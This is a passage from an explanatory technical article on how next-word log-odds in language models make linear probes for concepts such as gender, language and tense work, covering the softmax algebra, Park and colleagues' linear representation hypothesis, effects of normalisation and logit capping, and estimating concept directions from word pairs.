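# How word log-odds explain linear probes for concepts in language models

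## Next-word probabilities, log-odds and linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as its language or tense, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Language models are networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next word, and researchers use probes to find out what information these models' internal vectors carry. They usually fit a probe's weights to labelled examples. For some concepts, the weights can instead come from the vectors that the model's own output layer stores for words such as "king" and "queen". This follows from a short piece of algebra about ratios of next-word probabilities.

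A weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's vectors can often tell French from Spanish, because a flat boundary separates the vectors for the two languages. This is not an obvious result, since the model passes its input through many layers of non-linear operations and nothing in that design plainly guarantees such a boundary. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran the same sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98 to 99% of the sentences lay closest to the average vector of their own language, a test that amounts to drawing flat boundaries between the three. Using a classifier for over 200 languages, they also found that language identity stayed strongly recoverable throughout the model.

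Perhaps a more flexible classifier would do much better? Mostly not. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, compared linear probes with small non-linear networks on five languages in six models. In five of the models the switch changed average accuracy by half a point or less; in GPT-OSS-20B it gained 4.5 points. (The introduction claims 99.8% average accuracy for the linear probes. The paper's own table has model averages between 85.5% and 96.2%, which are the figures to use. Guessing would give 20%.)

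Tense is even easier to probe for. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a perfect F1 (an accuracy-like score with a maximum of 1) for tense at the best layer of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 0.98 for aspect, which marks an action as completed or ongoing. Some of this is less impressive than it sounds, because the probes already scored above 0.9 on the vectors that enter the first layer, presumably because "drove" and "will drive" show their tense before the network processes them. The probes might also be memorising vocabulary. Li and Subramani (2025) checked for this across 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing* by giving each word form a random label and fitting the same probes again. Accuracy on real inflections such as past tense and plural stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 in English, and across languages it exceeded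 the random-label accuracy by roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

Linear probes give less clear results for gender. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct detected gender-associated wording with 0.988 accuracy, but identified the gender of the name signed under a message with only 0.717 accuracy at its best layer, where chance is 0.5. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports similar accuracy, about 60 to 75%, for simple classifiers on the vectors of first names. The claim that a model represents gender linearly can therefore be checked only if it specifies which evidence of gender the probe has to pick up.

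### From a context to a probability

A language model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. For their experiments in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) used LLaMA-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer keeps "king" whole but splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess". The model turns each token of the context into a vector, and each layer updates those vectors using information from earlier positions in the text. After the last layer and a final normalisation, the vector at the last position is the *final representation* of the context $x$, written $\lambda(x)$. In LLaMA-2 7B it has 4,096 coordinates.

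The output layer holds one vector of the same length for every token $y$ in the vocabulary, the *unembedding vector* $\gamma(y)$. The dot product of $\lambda(x)$ and $\gamma(y)$ (multiply matching coordinates, add the results) is the token's *logit*, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

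Take a toy model with two coordinates and three tokens, and a context for which $\lambda(x) = (2, 1)$:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| queen | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| crown | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. All the complicated computation goes into producing $\lambda(x)$. The model then computes only one dot product per token and a softmax.

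### Log-odds and the logistic function

The odds of one outcome against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the toy model, the odds of "queen" against "king" are 0.245/0.665, about 0.368, so the log-odds are −1. Log-odds of zero mean that the two words are equally likely, and swapping the words flips the sign. Much of the literature also uses "logit" for log-odds, which can be confusing because the logit of "queen" here is 1, while its log-odds against "king" are −1.

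The logistic function goes the other way, from log-odds back to a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For $z = -1$, the logistic function gives 0.269. This is the probability of "queen" given that the next word is either "queen" or "king", which excludes the third token. Calculating it from the original probabilities gives the same value, 0.245/(0.245 + 0.665) ≈ 0.269.

Logistic regression makes a probe out of this function. Let $h$ be a vector from the model and $W$ a property with two values, 0 and 1. The probe consists of a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and it predicts

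$$P(W = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The log-odds of the property are a linear function of the vector $h$. Each coordinate of $h$ contributes its value times a fixed weight, regardless of the other coordinates. For LLaMA-2 7B, this function has 4,096 weights and one offset.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) spells out the usual way to find them. Collect $N$ sentences $s_i$ with labels $y_i$, in this case 1 or 0 for grammatical or not. Run each through the model and keep the vector $h_i$ at its last token, which is generally a punctuation mark. Then choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise

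$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $p(y_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A confident mistake costs a great deal under the first term. The second keeps the weights small, and a separate set of sentences serves to tune its strength $\alpha$. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

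Studies differ in which vector they use as $h$, and this matters when comparing probes. Kim and Lee took the last token's vector, as above. Martins and Dunn averaged the vectors of all tokens in the sentence, while Klerings and colleagues summed the token vectors and divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Only the last token's vector, taken after the final normalisation, is the $\lambda(x)$ in the softmax formula, so an exact result about $\lambda(x)$ does not necessarily hold for an average.

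The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers, because they measure the network without influencing it. Park and colleagues added definitions for language models that are precise enough to prove that a direction computed from word vectors alone, without any labelled text, acts as a linear probe.

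Alain and Bengio also had a partial answer to the puzzle. A classification network ends in a linear classifier, so training directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. But this argument covers only the classes that the network learns to output. A language model's classes are tokens, not concepts such as "this text is in French", so extending the argument to concepts requires a definition of a concept.

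### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues start from the intuition that a concept is anything about the output that can change while everything else stays fixed. They model a concept as a latent variable $W$ that the context causes and that in turn helps cause the output word. For example, a context about a monarch makes a male or a female referent more or less likely, and the referent's gender helps determine whether the next word is "king" or "queen". The variable is "latent" because it does not itself appear in the text, and it need not exist inside the network either. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a short talk on this work, Veitch (2023) says explicitly that concepts need no "ontological status for the model"; they are distinctions that people can articulate.

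The theory covers binary concepts and gives each one an order, such as male⇒female, where the concept's value $W$ is 0 for male and 1 for female. Reversing the order reverses the sign of any vector that represents the concept. The theory also assumes that the sampled word determines $W$, so "king" implies $W = 0$. Under this assumption, a list of *counterfactual pairs* is enough to specify a concept. Each pair consists of two words, $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$, that differ only in the value of $W$. For male⇒female, "king" and "queen" are one such pair, and "man" and "woman" are another.

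This is a strong assumption. Many words don't indicate gender, so *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, puts words like "friend" in a separate neutral category. Tokens can also be ambiguous. "Bas" is French for "down", but in LLaMA-2's vocabulary the same token also begins "basalt" and "basilica", so you can't tell the language from sampling it. And some things researchers look for inside models have no opposite word that could form a counterfactual pair. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that other researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The definition works reasonably well for language, tense, number and grammatical or lexical gender, which is why these are common examples.

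Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely of each other, meaning that a suitable word exists for every combination of their values. Male⇒female and English⇒French pass the test:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

English⇒French and English⇒Russian fail it, because a word with value 1 on both would have to be French and Russian at once. Separability is a matter of which words are possible and has nothing to do with how often they occur together. If most French text were about men, the two concepts would correlate in any sample of French and English writing, and all four cells of the table would still have their word. (A trained probe can pick up such a correlation, which is one reason to want a direction that comes from word pairs instead.)

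### What "linear representation" means

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in a vector space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Veitch calls the hypothesis folk wisdom, and says he soon stopped asking whether it was true and tried to work out what it meant. Park and colleagues found that the name covers three different ideas.

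The subspace idea comes from older work on word vectors. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" should be parallel to the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". If every pair for a concept behaves like this, their common direction represents the concept. How well this holds depends a good deal on the words chosen. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions of this kind in its original evaluation but under 30% on a larger test set.

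In the measurement sense, a concept has a linear representation if its log-odds are a linear function of the model's vector for the context. A linear probe computes this function, and its weights represent the concept.

On the intervention idea, a concept is represented by a vector that changes it. For example, adding the vector to the model's representation switches the output from English to French without changing its meaning or anything else.

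A model could satisfy one of these ideas without another. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe could recover the gender of the sign-off name better than chance, yet the names had no effect on the model's answers, so the answers did not seem to depend on what the probe had found. The subspace idea concerns the unembedding vectors of words, while the measurement idea concerns representations of contexts. There is no reason in advance to expect the difference between the output-layer vectors for "queen" and "king" to help classify a sentence from French Wikipedia.

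The central claim of Park and colleagues is that if the unembedding vectors in each of a concept's counterfactual word pairs differ along the same direction, then the dot product of that direction with the final representation gives the log-odds between the two words of any such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. This follows from the softmax formula, which uses the dot product of the final representation with each word's unembedding vector.

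## Deriving the linear log-odds for a word pair and for a concept

The softmax formula gives every next token the same denominator, a sum over the whole vocabulary. If you divide the probability of one token, $y_1$, by the probability of another, $y_0$, in the same context $x$, that sum cancels:

$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y_1))}{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y_0))}$$

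Taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, and both dot products contain $\lambda(x)$, so

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)\big)$$

In the earlier toy model, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is (−1, 1). Its dot product with $\lambda(x) = (2, 1)$ is −1, which matches the log-odds calculated from the two probabilities.

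The right-hand side has the form of a logistic-regression probe with weights $\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)$ and zero offset, but it needs no fitting. The two words are equally likely where the dot product is zero, which is a flat boundary through the origin. In LLaMA-2 7B, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" depend only on how far $\lambda(x)$ extends along one direction, so moving $\lambda(x)$ within the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to that direction doesn't change the log-odds.

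### The identity holds for every pair of tokens

The derivation doesn't require the two words to be related. In the toy model, the vector for "crown" minus the vector for "queen" is (1, −3), which gives log-odds of 2 − 3 = −1. The probabilities give the same result (0.090/0.245 is about 0.368, or $e^{-1}$). LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens form about 512 million pairs, and all of them have exactly linear log-odds, including pairs like "basil" and "Tuesday" if both are single tokens.

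The identity also holds exactly for a model with random weights, before any training. So if a linear function of the final representation perfectly predicts the model's log-odds of "queen" versus "king", this confirms that the model has a softmax output layer, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything about gender.

The identity is still useful for measurement. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how copying internal states between runs of a model changes its answer, for instance from "great" to "terrible" after a film review. As their measure, they used the log-odds of the two answers, computed by subtracting one logit from the other.

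We use the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" because the model's probabilities don't determine the vector for "queen" alone. Park and colleagues point out that adding the same constant vector to every unembedding vector leaves the softmax unchanged, since it shifts all logits in a given context by the same amount and the shift cancels. The logit of "queen" could therefore be 1 in one model and 1,000 in another with identical behaviour, while the difference between the logits of "queen" and "king" would be the same in both.

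The identity holds only for single tokens, so it does not extend to "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess". The probability of "princess" is the probability of "prin" times the probability of "cess" after "prin", and the second factor comes from a different final representation. The log-odds also describe the next word rather than the text so far. After "She curtsied to the", a model may well give "king" a higher probability than "queen". A direction built from those two words would then correctly indicate male, although the sentence is about a woman.

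### One direction for many pairs

A concept needs more than one pair of words. For a vector $v$, Park and colleagues define $\text{Cone}(v)$ as the set of all its positive multiples, $\{\alpha v : \alpha > 0\}$. Their Definition 2.1 then requires of a concept $W$ that

$$\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0)) \in \text{Cone}(\bar\gamma_W)$$

for all of its counterfactual pairs. (They write "almost surely", because they treat the pair as a random draw.) A vector $\bar\gamma_W$ that satisfies this is the concept's *unembedding direction*; their own term is "unembedding representation". The restriction to positive multiples makes this stricter than the subspace idea. If "woman" minus "man" pointed in exactly the opposite direction to "queen" minus "king", the two differences would lie on one line, yet a high score would mean female for one pair and male for the other. The definition fixes $\bar\gamma_W$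 only up to a positive factor, so its length is a matter of convention.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the definition to a model with several binary concepts. Switching one concept from 0 to 1 must move the unembedding vector in the same direction, whatever values the other concepts have. If gender and language are two of the concepts, "reine" minus "roi" must point in the same direction as "queen" minus "king".

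Park and colleagues' Theorem 2.2 follows directly. If $\bar\gamma_W$ is the unembedding direction of $W$, then for any final representation $\lambda$

$$\log\frac{P(Y = Y(1) \mid Y \in \{Y(0), Y(1)\}, \lambda)}{P(Y = Y(0) \mid Y \in \{Y(0), Y(1)\}, \lambda)} = \alpha\, \lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W$$

where $\alpha > 0$ depends on the pair but not on the context. The proof takes two steps:

1. Restricting the output to two words divides both probabilities by the same total, so their ratio doesn't change. By the identity, the left-hand side equals $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0)))$.
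2. By Definition 2.1, the difference in brackets is $\alpha\bar\gamma_W$ for some positive $\alpha$.

(Readers of the original should watch the sign. Its explanation in words has the probability of "king" on the left-hand side, but for male⇒female $Y(1)$ is "queen".)

The factor $\alpha$ is the length of the pair's difference relative to the length of $\bar\gamma_W$. The farther apart two words' vectors are, the larger $\alpha$ is, and the more their log-odds change for a given change in $\lambda$. Park and colleagues note that "king" and "queen" may have a different $\alpha$ from "roi" and "reine", although the direction is the same for both pairs.

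The theorem is close to a tautology, since anything surprising about it is already in the definition. The converse also holds. If a single vector gives the log-odds of every pair up to a positive factor, and the final representations do not all lie in some smaller subspace, then the differences must be parallel. The definition and the theorem's conclusion therefore describe the same fact, but the definition is much easier to check. It concerns a few dozen stored vectors, which anyone with the weights can look up without running the model, while the conclusion covers every context the model could read.

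Whether a model satisfies the definition has to be tested, and an untrained model would fail badly. If the unembedding vectors are independent and random with 4,096 coordinates, the difference vectors of two word pairs with no word in common are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.016 in absolute value, compared with 1 for parallel vectors.

In trained models the differences are parallel only approximately. For a pair whose difference is $\alpha\bar\gamma_W + \varepsilon$, with a leftover vector $\varepsilon$, the log-odds are

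$$\alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W + \lambda\cdot\varepsilon$$

The second term varies with the context. When it is larger in magnitude than the first and has the opposite sign, the direction gives the wrong answer for that pair. This happens most easily near the boundary, where the first term is small.

### From a pair to the concept

Theorem 2.2 assumes that the next word is one of two words. A person using a probe usually wants to know whether the next word is female or male, whichever pair it comes from. The log-odds for this broader question are not exactly a linear function of $\lambda$, even when the pairs are perfectly parallel.

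In a new toy model with four words, the first coordinate represents gender and the second separates royalty from ordinary people. "Queen" minus "king" is (2, 0) and "woman" minus "man" is (1, 0), so the definition holds exactly with $\bar\gamma_W = (1, 0)$, where $\alpha$ is 2 for the royal pair and 1 for the ordinary pair.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Probability at λ = (0.5, 1) | Probability at λ = (0.5, −1) |
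|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 1) | 0.245 | 0.043 |
| queen | (2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.117 |
| man | (0, −1) | 0.033 | 0.317 |
| woman | (1, −1) | 0.055 | 0.523 |

The direction gives a context the score $s = \lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W$, which is 0.5 in both contexts. In both, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are 1 and those of "woman" against "man" are 0.5, as the theorem requires. But the log-odds for the concept differ, because the two female words together have a probability of 0.72 in the first context and 0.64 in the second, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.95 and 0.57.

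To see why, number the pairs $i = 1, \dots, n$ and write $y_i^0$ and $y_i^1$ for the words of pair $i$. By the theorem, $P(y_i^1) = P(y_i^0)\,e^{\alpha_i s}$. Adding up over all pairs and dividing by the total probability of the concept-0 words gives

$$\log\frac{\sum_i P(y_i^1)}{\sum_i P(y_i^0)} = \log\sum_i q_i\, e^{\alpha_i s}, \qquad q_i = \frac{P(y_i^0)}{\sum_j P(y_j^0)}$$

The weight $q_i$ is pair $i$'s share of the total probability of the concept-0 words. In the first context, "king" has 88% of the male probability, so the royal pair, which has the larger $\alpha$, gets most of the weight. In the second context, "man" has 88%. The shares depend on all of $\lambda$, including the second coordinate, which is unrelated to gender.

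The sum is a weighted average of the numbers $e^{\alpha_i s}$, and several facts follow from that:

- The concept log-odds always have the same sign as $s$. Every $\alpha_i$ is positive, so if $s$ is positive, every term in the average exceeds 1 and so does the average.
- They lie between the smallest and the largest $\alpha_i s$. In the example that means between 0.5 and 1.
- If all $\alpha_i$ equal one value $\alpha$, the shares drop out and the concept log-odds are exactly $\alpha s$.

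When $s$ is small, the concept log-odds are close to $s$ times the share-weighted average of the $\alpha_i$. This approximation gives 0.94 and 0.56 for the two contexts; the exact values are 0.95 and 0.57.

In a plot of concept log-odds against $s$, the toy model's contexts would fill a wedge between two lines through the origin, with slopes 1 and 2. A male/female probe with its threshold at zero will therefore always pick the gender with the higher summed probability in the model. Ranking contexts by score, however, can give a different order from ranking them by concept log-odds. For example, the context (0.6, −1) has a higher score than (0.5, 1) but lower concept log-odds (0.69 against 0.95). Thresholds other than zero are also unreliable, because contexts with the same score, such as 0.5, can have different probabilities of a female word.

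In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues need the stronger property. They measure the probability of a concept by summing over all its pairs, as above, and assume that this probability is a logistic function of one dot product for every possible $\lambda$, which they describe as a stringent requirement. When the pairs are parallel, equal values of $\alpha_i$ are enough to meet this requirement and to make every output distribution "concept-factorizable", the paper's term for having the same odds in every pair.

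The paper's measurements suggest that the assumption fails to some degree. In Gemma-3-4B, final representations altered with the paper's own editing method to strengthen a concept typically had lower concept log-odds than those of real contexts with the same score. Unequal $\alpha_i$ may not be the cause, because the comparison used directions averaged over contexts rather than differences between word pairs, and those directions may have been slightly off.

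The sign rule also requires each word to belong to exactly one pair, which isn't true in real vocabularies. "Buy" and "purchase" both translate to "acheter", a case Park and colleagues ran into with English⇒French. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ for both pairs. At $s = 0$ all three words are equally likely, so English has twice the probability of French, and the concept log-odds are −0.69 instead of zero. They reach zero only at $s = 0.69$. Words with no partner cause the same kind of shift. Leaving such words out of the sum avoids this, but the log-odds then measure a narrower concept.

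### Log-odds do not show whether either word is likely

If we add the word "the" to the toy model with unembedding vector (0, 5), its logit in the context (0.5, 1) is 5 and its probability is 93%. "Queen" drops from 67% to 4.6% and "king" from 25% to 1.7%. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are still exactly 1, and the concept log-odds are still 0.95, because neither calculation includes "the".

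The score is conditional on the next word being one of the two, so the direction gives a score even when both words are implausible. After "Preheat the oven to 200", for example, the score still correctly shows whether the model gives "king" or "queen" the higher probability, though neither is a plausible next word. It helps to check the total probability of the concept's words before interpreting a score.

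Park and colleagues make a related complaint about experiments that report only changes in log-odds, writing that "logit differences are not probabilities". The same increase in log-odds can also change the probability by very different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability of "queen" within the pair from 50% to 73%, while going from 5 to 6 raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%.

### Biases and temperature

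The theorem covers a bare softmax output layer, so, as Lee and colleagues stress, it applies only to the representation immediately before the unembedding step. Real models often add operations around that step, and anyone building a probe has to know which parts of the result still hold.

Some output layers add a bias $b(y)$ to each token's logit. The log-odds of pair $i$ become

$$\alpha_i s + b(y_i^1) - b(y_i^0)$$

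This is still a linear function of $\lambda$, now with an offset. For a single pair, the offset only moves the threshold away from zero. But different pairs can have different thresholds, and then no single threshold works for the concept. If the bias difference is 0.5 for a pair with $\alpha = 2$ and −0.5 for a pair with $\alpha = 1$, the thresholds are at $s = -0.25$ and $s = 0.5$. For any score in between, the two log-odds have opposite signs and so indicate different genders. The pairs share a threshold only if their bias differences are proportional to their $\alpha_i$.

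Temperature is a positive number $T$ that divides all logits before the softmax to make sampling more or less random. It also divides the log-odds of every word pair by $T$, so their sign never changes. The concept log-odds keep their sign too, but they do not scale by exactly the same factor, because temperature also changes the shares $q_i$. For the context (0.5, 1), setting $T = 0.5$ doubles the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 1 to exactly 2, while the concept log-odds go from 0.95 to 1.99. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens altogether, which gives those words probability zero and leaves them without finite log-odds. Computing the log-odds from the full distribution avoids this problem.

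### Normalisation

The theorem is exact for the final representation, whatever normalisation the model uses. But tools for inspecting models often return the last layer's output from *before* the final normalisation, written $h$ here, and for $h$ the kind of normalisation matters.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a method now known as RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it. With a learned gain vector $g$, which multiplies each coordinate separately (written $\odot$), it computes

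$$\lambda = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Substituting this into the theorem gives the log-odds of pair $i$ as

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\text{RMS}(h)}\; h\cdot(g\odot\bar\gamma_W)$$

The divisor is positive, so the sign depends only on the dot product, and the boundary between the two words is still flat. But the log-odds are no longer linear in $h$. Doubling $h$ doubles both the dot product and the divisor, so the log-odds don't change. In two dimensions with a gain of 1, the states (3, 4) and (3, 1) have the same first coordinate, but the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in the four-word model are 1.70 for the first state and 2.68 for the second.

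The formula also shows that the right direction for $h$ is $g\odot\bar\gamma_W$. Omitting the gain $g$ means testing a different direction, $\bar\gamma_W$. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, avoids this error by first multiplying the gain into the unembedding matrix, leaving only the division by the root mean square. It then treats this divisor as fixed, which makes the logits linear in $h$. To support treating it as fixed, the paper reports that replacing any single component's output changed the final root mean square only slightly.

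In practice, the divisor probably matters little for small changes to $h$. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at the gradient of the log-odds with respect to $h$, which points in the direction that raises the log-odds fastest. If the log-odds were linear in $h$, this gradient would be the same in every context. They found that on tasks with two fixed answers, in models that do not cap their logits, the gradients point in almost exactly the same direction. One reason is that, under RMSNorm, the gradient departs from the fixed direction $g\odot\bar\gamma_W$ only to the extent that $h$ itself points along that direction, and this overlap tends to be small when $h$ has thousands of coordinates. The length of the gradient still varies with $\text{RMS}(h)$, so equal steps in different contexts can change the log-odds by different amounts.

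LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. In the definition that *LEMON* (2023) gives, it then applies a gain and adds a learned shift vector $\beta$. Write $\bar h$ for the state with its mean subtracted and $\text{sd}(h)$ for the standard deviation. The log-odds of pair $i$ are

$$\alpha_i\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot(g\odot\bar\gamma_W)}{\text{sd}(h)} + \beta\cdot\bar\gamma_W\right)$$

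Without the shift, LayerNorm behaves like RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the two methods are identical for vectors with zero mean, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out. With a shift, the boundary lies where $\bar h\cdot(g\odot\bar\gamma_W)$ equals $-\text{sd}(h)\,(\beta\cdot\bar\gamma_W)$. The standard deviation is not linear in $h$, so the boundary is curved unless $\beta$ is perpendicular to $\bar\gamma_W$. A linear probe on the unnormalised state can then misclassify contexts even if the word pairs are perfectly parallel. Applying the model's own final normalisation first and using $\lambda$ avoids this problem.

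### Capped logits

Some models change the logits after computing them, and here switching to $\lambda$ doesn't help. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, confirms that these models pass their final logits through

$$z \leftarrow 30\,\tanh(z/30)$$

This "soft cap" hardly changes small logits and keeps all logits between −30 and 30. Since the function always increases, the word with the higher raw logit also has the higher capped logit, so the cap preserves the sign of each pair's log-odds. It also preserves the sign of the concept's log-odds, because when $s$ is positive, every concept-1 word is still more likely than its partner.

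Capping changes the size of the log-odds. Suppose that the raw logits of "queen" and "king" are 12 and 10 in one context and 42 and 40 in another. The raw difference is 2 both times, but after capping, the log-odds are 1.75 in the first context and 0.46 in the second, where the capping curve is flatter. The log-odds now depend on how high the two logits are, not just on their difference, so no direction in the space of final representations gives them exactly. Capping can even change how contexts rank for a single pair, since a context with a larger raw difference can have smaller log-odds after capping.

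*Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model built for mathematical reasoning, describes a variant of Gemma 2's capping that maps each logit $z$ to $23\,\sigma((z+5)/7.5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This map also increases everywhere, so it preserves the sign of the log-odds but not necessarily their linearity in $\lambda$. Anyone with access to the weights can subtract the raw logits, whose difference is exactly linear in $\lambda$. But in a capped model, that difference is not the log-odds of the probabilities the model samples from.

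## Estimating a concept direction from word pairs and testing it

To check whether a concept has an unembedding direction, Park and colleagues use a procedure with five steps:

1. List counterfactual pairs for the concept.
2. Drop every pair in which either word takes more than one token.
3. Subtract the unembedding vectors within each pair and average the differences.
4. Project each pair's difference on a direction estimated from the other pairs.
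5. Project the differences between random pairs of tokens too, and compare.

### Choosing the pairs

The LLaMA-2 7B experiments used word pairs for 27 concepts. Most of the lists come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which groups word pairs by relation. ChatGPT-4 generated eight of the others, including the four translation lists, and the countries and capitals came from a public file.

One word pair is never enough to identify a concept. Golechha and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, point out that "king" and "queen" could also represent a change from words starting with "k" to words starting with "q", or from one playing card to the next. Adding "man" and "woman", which fit neither of those patterns, helps to single out gender.

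The average of the differences equals the average vector of the female words minus the average vector of the male words, so matching "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen" would give the same direction. The pairing keeps the two sets of words balanced, with a royal word on one side for every royal word on the other. Adding "soldier" to the male list and "nurse" to the female list would make the direction reflect occupation as well as gender.

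Step 2 is necessary because a split word like "princess" ("prin" and "cess") has no unembedding vector of its own. Dropping such words leaves mostly short, common ones, and sometimes very few of them. After this step, 11 pairs remain for gender, five for the prefix "un-" (able, unable), and four for pronoun to possessive (he, his).

The opposite problem, where one token serves several words, as with "bas", has no such fix. In French, "est" means "east" or "is", and in LLaMA-2 the same token begins "estuary", "estrogen" and "esthetics". Its single unembedding vector must produce a high logit both in French sentences and in English sentences about hormones, so the difference between "est" and "east" contains much more than a change of language. Park and colleagues say they could not correct for this and that it adds a lot of noise to their results. You can at least check which tokens in a list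 also begin unrelated words. Many tokenizers also store a word with and without a preceding space as separate tokens, so it is best to look up both words of a pair in the same form.

Park and colleagues started from the vocabulary instead of a word list in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They took contexts that usually precede a verb, such as "I don't want to", collected the tokens that a model might sample next, and had Claude identify the verbs and match up their forms. This gave more than 300 token pairs for verb forms and English⇒French. Words collected this way are already single tokens, but the method only suits concepts whose words appear in predictable positions.

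### Averaging, and leaving one pair out

Write $\delta_i = \gamma(y_i^1)-\gamma(y_i^0)$ for the difference in pair $i$. The estimated direction is the average

$$\tilde\gamma_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

which Park and colleagues then rescale to length one. To test pair $i$, they leave it out and average the other $n-1$ differences.

Leaving the pair out matters more than one might expect. Suppose that the $n$ differences have equal lengths and nothing in common, so that they are all perpendicular. Each of them still makes up part of the average, and its cosine with that average is $1/\sqrt{n}$. For some of the LLaMA-2 lists, this would give the following:

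| Concept | Example | Pairs | Cosine from unrelated differences if the pair stays in |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 | 0.13 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | 46 | 0.15 |
| country⇒capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 | 0.26 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 | 0.30 |
| pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | 4 | 0.50 |

With the pair left out, unrelated differences give a cosine close to zero for every concept in the table.

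The precaution fails if two pairs share a word. For unrelated unembedding vectors of equal length, the differences "black" minus "ant" and "black" minus "coal" have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "black". The study's list for thing⇒colour has 21 pairs, so some colours almost certainly repeat. If there were seven colours, each in three pairs, even random unembedding vectors would give each pair a cosine of about 0.16 with the average of the others. That is ten times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Leaving every pair that shares a word with the tested pair out of the average avoids this problem.

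The random pairs in step 5 give a baseline. Two tokens are equally likely to be drawn in either order, so the projections of the random pairs centre on zero for any direction. A concept passes if the projections of its own pairs lie clearly to the right of this baseline.

A positive projection only means that the concept-1 word scores higher than its partner along the direction, which can happen even if the differences are far from parallel. A stricter baseline shuffles the partners within the concept, so that "king" is paired with "woman", for example. Shuffling doesn't change the average projection on a fixed direction, but if the true partners differ in little besides gender, their differences should have higher cosines with the direction than the shuffled ones.

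### What the leftover does to the log-odds

Suppose that a pair's difference has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept direction. If $u$ is a vector of length one along that direction and $L$ is the length of the difference, then

$$\delta = L\,(0.6\,u + 0.8\,e)$$

where $e$ also has length one and is perpendicular to $u$. The factor is 0.8 because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. So the leftover, or residual, is longer than the part along the direction. It also enters the log-odds of the pair:

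$$\lambda\cdot\delta = L\,(0.6\,\lambda\cdot u + 0.8\,\lambda\cdot e)$$

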